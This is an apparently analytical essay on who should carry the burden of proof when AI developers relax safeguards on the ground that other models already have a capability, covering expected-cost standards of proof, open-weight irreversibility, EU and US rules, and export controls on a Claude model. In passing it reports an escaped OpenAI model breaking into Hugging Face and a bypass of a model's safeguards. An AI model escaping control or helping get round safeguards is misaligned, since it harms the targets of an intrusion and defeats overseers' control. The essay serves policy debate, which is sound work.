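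So far, the events of 2026 don't look much like a race to the bottom. In August, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3 with weak safeguards, OpenAI made a new kind of monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, even though it adds about 20% to the computing required. In September, OpenAI said that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for hacking and would need stronger safeguards before release. Anthropic went further on 30 November, when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), and it did so without waiting for its competitors.

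Companies also have selfish reasons to behave like this. Williams and colleagues mention that a good safety record can attract customers and staff, prepare a company for future regulation and protect its reputation after an accident.

Still, the clauses haven't been tested under much pressure. OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models were well ahead of GLM-5.3 at hacking, so neither company could have argued that the same capability was already available. OpenAI also had to account for a recent break-in. The pressure will be much greater when a free model matches a paid model whose safeguards are driving customers away.

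All three companies say they can't solve this problem alone. Anthropic would like outside bodies to decide which developers must show that their models are safe and whether they have succeeded, with similar standards across countries. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for joint action by the leading developers, combined with government measures that change their incentives. Google DeepMind says the whole field would have to adopt its recommended security for models that can fully automate AI research. Any such agreement would need to include Chinese developers, or American companies could keep making the same argument about the next model from Z.ai or Moonshot.

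## Who should have to prove it

Suppose a company wants to drop a filter because a downloadable model already gives people what the filter blocks, and the company's evidence for this is decent but incomplete. Whether the filter stays depends on who has the burden of proof, meaning who must supply the evidence and loses the argument without it. If the company has the burden, the filter stays until the company proves its case. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be. In an American criminal trial, the prosecution has the burden and the standard is very high. In an ordinary lawsuit, the claimant has the burden but usually only has to show that the claim is more likely true than false.

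Requiring the developer to prove that a capability is already widely available may be less strict than it sounds. If the standard of proof is low enough, one favourable benchmark score would meet it.

### How sure is sure enough?

A simple rule gives a standard of proof. Let p be the probability that the company is right that others have the capability and that dropping the filter would add no meaningful risk. Let L be the harm if the company drops the filter and is wrong. Let K be the loss if it keeps the filter although it was right, from customers turned away and useful work left undone.

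expected cost of relaxing = (1 − p) × L

expected cost of keeping = p × K

Relaxing is better when the first cost is smaller than the second:

(1 − p) × L < p × K

L < p × (L + K)

p > L / (L + K)

If L is nine times K, the company should relax only when p is above 90%. If L is 99 times K, the threshold is 99%. If L and K are equal, the threshold is 50%, as in an ordinary lawsuit.

L is an average over everything that might happen, so it can be much smaller than the worst-case loss. If dropping the filter on a false claim would raise the chance of a $9 billion attack by one percentage point, L is $90 million. If keeping the filter needlessly would cost $10 million, the standard of proof is 90%.

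Under this rule, who has to prove the claim depends partly on what people assume before anyone has tested it. Someone with no evidence either way might start at 50%. When L is larger than K, that isn't enough to remove the filter, so it stays until somebody supplies evidence for removing it. Getting from 50% to 90% takes evidence that is nine times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. But someone who starts at 95%, perhaps because open models have usually caught up by now, would drop the filter at once, and a critic would have to supply evidence for keeping it.

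### Weights that nobody can take back

A company that learns it was wrong to remove a filter from a closed model can restore the filter, but open-weight models have "no undo button" (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025).

Suppose that acting on a false claim causes $3 million of harm a month, that needless caution costs $1 million a month, and that three more months of testing would settle the matter. With a filter on a closed model, either mistake lasts three months:

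L = 3 × $3 million = $9 million

K = 3 × $1 million = $3 million

standard = 9 / (9 + 3) = 75%

If the company publishes the weights instead, the harm continues after the tests have revealed the mistake. Say it lasts three years, until better defences make the capability harmless. Waiting still costs only $3 million, because the company can publish the weights once the tests are done:

L = 36 × $3 million = $108 million

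standard = 108 / (108 + 3) ≈ 97%

The monthly costs are the same in both cases. The standard of proof is higher for open weights because the company can release withheld weights later but can't take back published ones.

This argument works only if waiting produces an answer. If the tests settled nothing and the company held the weights back for all three years, K would be $36 million and the standard would fall to 75% again. People who ask for a delay should say what they expect to learn from it, and by when.

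### Disagreements about L and K

Two people can agree that a claim is 95% likely to be true and still disagree about what to do. Someone who thinks wrongly relaxing the safeguard is nine times as bad as wrongly keeping it would relax it, and someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad would keep it. More testing might not settle their disagreement, because they don't disagree about the model.

L is especially hard to estimate in biology, where it may be a tiny change in the chance of an enormous disaster. The benefits of openness are uncertain too. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU's economy, but acknowledge that few studies measure the economic effect of advanced open-weight models.

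If people can already download a model that does the dangerous thing, they can probably also use it for much of the useful work, so they lose less when a company withholds another one. A developer is using two different baselines if it measures the risk of its release against existing models but counts the whole benefit of open AI in the release's favour.

The developer and its customers bear most of K, while strangers bear most of L. Suppose L is 99 times K, but the developer would bear only a tenth of L, through lawsuits and a damaged reputation. If it considered only its own costs, it would act once it was 9.9 / 10.9, or about 91%, sure, instead of 99%. Even an honest developer therefore shouldn't set its own standard.

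A single test may also fail to meet a very high standard, because assessments can contain mistakes. Japan's AI Safety Institute, for example, nearly published a badly wrong score for GLM-5.3. Suppose one assessment in 20 contains a mistake that makes its result no better than a coin toss, and the other 19 are always right. If a claim has a 50% chance of being true before the test, a favourable result raises that to 97.5%, still short of 99%. A second favourable result, from people who wouldn't repeat the same mistake, could raise it above 99%.

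### The case for making the developer prove it

The developer has the model before anyone else, knows how it was trained, and employs the people best able to get its full performance. It also benefits from the release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* argues that developers should have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. It suggests this could encourage companies to release models in phases and compete to make the best safety case.

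As with an equivalence test, the developer would also have a reason to collect more evidence.

The main objection is that the developer would be judging its own product. It could choose the benchmark and the baseline, run five comparisons and publish only the best one. CAISI's unpublished test contradicted Z.ai's flattering account of GLM-5.2's coding ability, which shows why somebody else has to check.

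A duty to prove safety also burdens only the developers who accept it. OpenAI tested gpt-oss at length before publishing it. Within weeks, according to the opinion article in Transformer, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. Those models then became part of the baseline for everyone else, so a careful developer's best evidence that a capability is already available may be a model whose own developer did not prove it safe.

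### The case for making critics prove it

*Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, gives the best case for putting the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. It argues that open models bring competition, innovation and transparency, while the evidence that they add risk was "quite limited". Some proposed rules would also hurt open developers most. For example, if developers were liable for whatever people produce with their models, an open developer would be liable even when strangers had modified the model.

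Anyone can imagine a disaster, and no developer can prove that nobody will ever cause one. If imagining a disaster were enough to block a release, universities and small companies could hardly publish anything, since few of them could pay for a $1.9 million laboratory trial. Releasing a model sometimes brings benefits quickly. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's escaped model broke into the company.

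Evidence that a harm exists doesn't show that a particular restriction would prevent it. Stanford HAI accepted that some harms were better documented, including sexual images of children and of adults who hadn't consented. But even for these harms, it objected to requiring licenses for models that take a lot of computing power to train, because the image models behind this abuse take far less.

Critics can't test a model that only its developer has. They can test it once the weights are public, but by then it is too late to restrict it. Özcan and colleagues also warn against treating the absence of catastrophic misuse so far as evidence of safety. Waiting for proof of harm is reasonable for spam, which is frequent and mostly harmless, but it is a poor way to deal with an event that might happen once and kill thousands of people.

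Critics could still reasonably carry a smaller burden of proof. Before a developer has to run expensive tests, critics should name an attacker, a type of harm and a plausible way the model could help. This would rule out objections based on imagination alone, and critics can do it without access to the model.

### The case for a public evaluator

Neither side can test the other's models fairly. The Next Web reported that when the non-profit SaferAI compared GLM-5.2 with closed models, GLM-5.2 refused none of the dangerous tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish its cyber benchmark.

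Refusals distort harmless-looking tests as well. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how the testing company Vals AI gave Claude Fable 5 a set of graduate-level science questions and passed the ones it refused to Claude Opus 4.8. The combined score was 93.18%, the second best. Counting the refusals as failures lowered it to 55.56%, in 94th place. Neither score measures how well Fable 5 would have done on its own without its safeguards.

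A public evaluator can avoid this problem if companies trust it with unfiltered models, as they did when CAISI tested GLM-5.2 against its American rivals. Companies would be much less willing to give such models to a competitor.

But public bodies have interests too. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* quotes a report that the department's secretary, Howard Lutnick, had met several AI companies to discuss helping American open models catch up with Chinese ones. Officials might find it awkward to announce that an American open model was too dangerous to publish. The evaluator should therefore have a protected budget and the right to publish findings that its government dislikes. A second institute, preferably in another country, should repeat the most important tests.

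Publishing the proof can be dangerous, whoever produces it, because attackers can learn from it which model to download and perhaps how to use it. But if the evaluator keeps the details secret, outsiders can't check its claim. A sensible compromise is to give the full evidence to a regulator and a second evaluator, and to publish the models' names, the date, the general type of task and the result. If even a model's name would help attackers, the evaluator could withhold it until defenders have had time to prepare.

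The three positions can be combined. Critics name a plausible threat, the developer supplies the evidence, and a public evaluator checks it. If the evidence remains unclear, decisions about open weights should usually go against the developer, because a delayed release can go ahead later.

Tse and colleagues would base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. A release that exceeds them would need the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One that equals them would need standard tests, and one well below them would need only a simplified evaluation. This would save small developers a lot of money, but distance from the frontier is a poor measure of danger. GLM-5.3 fell further behind the frontier between August and October without becoming any less dangerous. With a fixed danger threshold, developers' duties would not shrink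 just because other models had improved.

### Europe's two kinds of comparison

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) puts the burden of proof on the developer. A company that signs may release a model only if it has determined that the large-scale risks are acceptable, and it must send the EU's AI Office a detailed justification.

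The company has to leave a safety margin, partly in case its tests missed some of what the model can do. It must also list the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its justification. Where the data are too poor for a complete assessment, the chapter appeals to the precautionary principle.

The code allows comparisons with other models when a company studies the market, but it gives them a special legal effect in two cases. One concerns security, meaning protecting the weights from theft, and the other concerns safety.

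| | Security | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Which model can the company cite? | Any downloadable model that is more capable | A "safe reference model" that the company knows in detail |
| Is it enough for the two models to be equal? | No, the company's own model must be inferior | Yes, if its scores are no higher, within a negligible margin |
| What does the company gain? | It is exempt from the whole security commitment | It can skip outside testing and some reporting |

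The security rule incorporates almost all of the availability argument, but it doesn't define "inferior" for a model that is worse than a free model at hacking and better at biology. Under the code, rules should be read in light of their purpose of reducing large-scale risks, so a careful company would claim the exemption only if the free model were better at every dangerous task.

Under the safety rule, by contrast, a company can't defend its model just by pointing to one that is equally dangerous, because the reference model's risks must be acceptable. The reference model must also have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or have gone through the code's full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office. The company needs enough information about the reference model to have carried out that assessment itself. GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, would qualify only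 if it had been through this process and nobody had good reason to think its risks unacceptable.

The reference will often be one of the company's own models. Siméon Campos of SaferAI, in *The EU Code of Practice*, gives the example of a developer that trains a large, a medium and a small model together. If the developer can show that the largest is safe, it can use that result for a smaller one with similar safeguards. The company can use this comparison to avoid repeating tests, but not to excuse a danger.

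The code also addresses the problem of publishing proof. A company gives the AI Office its full report, except for anything national security law requires it to remove, and publishes a summary if one is needed, without details that would weaken the safeguards. The company must normally bring in independent evaluators as well, but it may go ahead without them if an early search finds nobody qualified.

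### American rules on disclosure

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for a report on open models from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department. The agency published the report in 2024, but President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that no enforceable federal framework specifically governed open-weight models.

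Since then, California has passed SB 53 and New York the RAISE Act. Mowshowitz, who hadn't yet read the whole bill, describes the FRONTIER Act in Congress as essentially a federal version of these two laws. He says the shared framework consists of published safety policies, definitions of catastrophic risk, and reports on models, incidents, and the risks of using models inside the company, with some room for redactions.

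Rules like these make a developer explain itself, but a burden of proof also means that the developer loses if the explanation fails. Mowshowitz notes that the federal bill doesn't require a developer to reduce catastrophic risk below any particular level. A company could publish an availability claim that readers could see was weak, and that alone wouldn't stop the release.

The bill would also put a new Commerce Department official in charge of enforcement, leave CAISI out, and permanently bar states from enforcing their own rules. Mowshowitz warns that nobody else could act if that official took no interest. Open-weight models face even less oversight. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary testing framework didn't cover them in the summer of 2026.

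### The order against Claude Fable 5

The US government abruptly put the burden of proof on the developer when it imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026. Anthropic said that the government's letter did not detail the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company had to argue its case with both models switched off and without knowing what standard it had to meet.

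In that case, Anthropic argued from the first day that the capability was available elsewhere, pointing to GPT-5.5. It supplied more evidence on 30 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, for one of them, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit it. Anthropic found that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

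This was much better evidence than the first statement because it named the task and the models. Kimi K2.7 also met the export-control test's requirement for a foreign source, which GPT-5.5 had not. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and published no success rates. CAISI's researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them extraordinarily strong. That supports a different claim, that Fable was hard to misuse.

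The government also gave a reason for the controls that didn't depend on whether the capability was already available. *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (ANI, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem and the controls were meant to make it do so. An unnamed official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). Anthropic disputed that there was a serious problem. Even if Anthropic was right that other models could do the same, officials could still worry about how it would respond to a more dangerous bypass.

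Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported that the government lifted the controls on 30 June after the Commerce Department reviewed its security concerns. Nobody outside the talks can tell whether the comparison, the filter or something else persuaded the officials.

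If Anthropic's claim was true, the new filter prevented little harm, and the losses it caused were an example of K. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter flagged more harmless coding requests. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reported that the model scored 54.8% on a software engineering test, roughly ten points lower than in June, while its results on other professional work hardly changed. Those losses were still small compared with the harm of leaving the model offline for everyone.

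Anthropic has since started working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of such bypasses. One of its four criteria is how far a bypass takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. This would make availability a regular part of deciding how urgently to respond. Because the comparison includes other AI models, the same bypass would score lower as those models improved. The June proposal didn't specify who would have to show that the weaker models could do the same thing, or how often the models would have to succeed.
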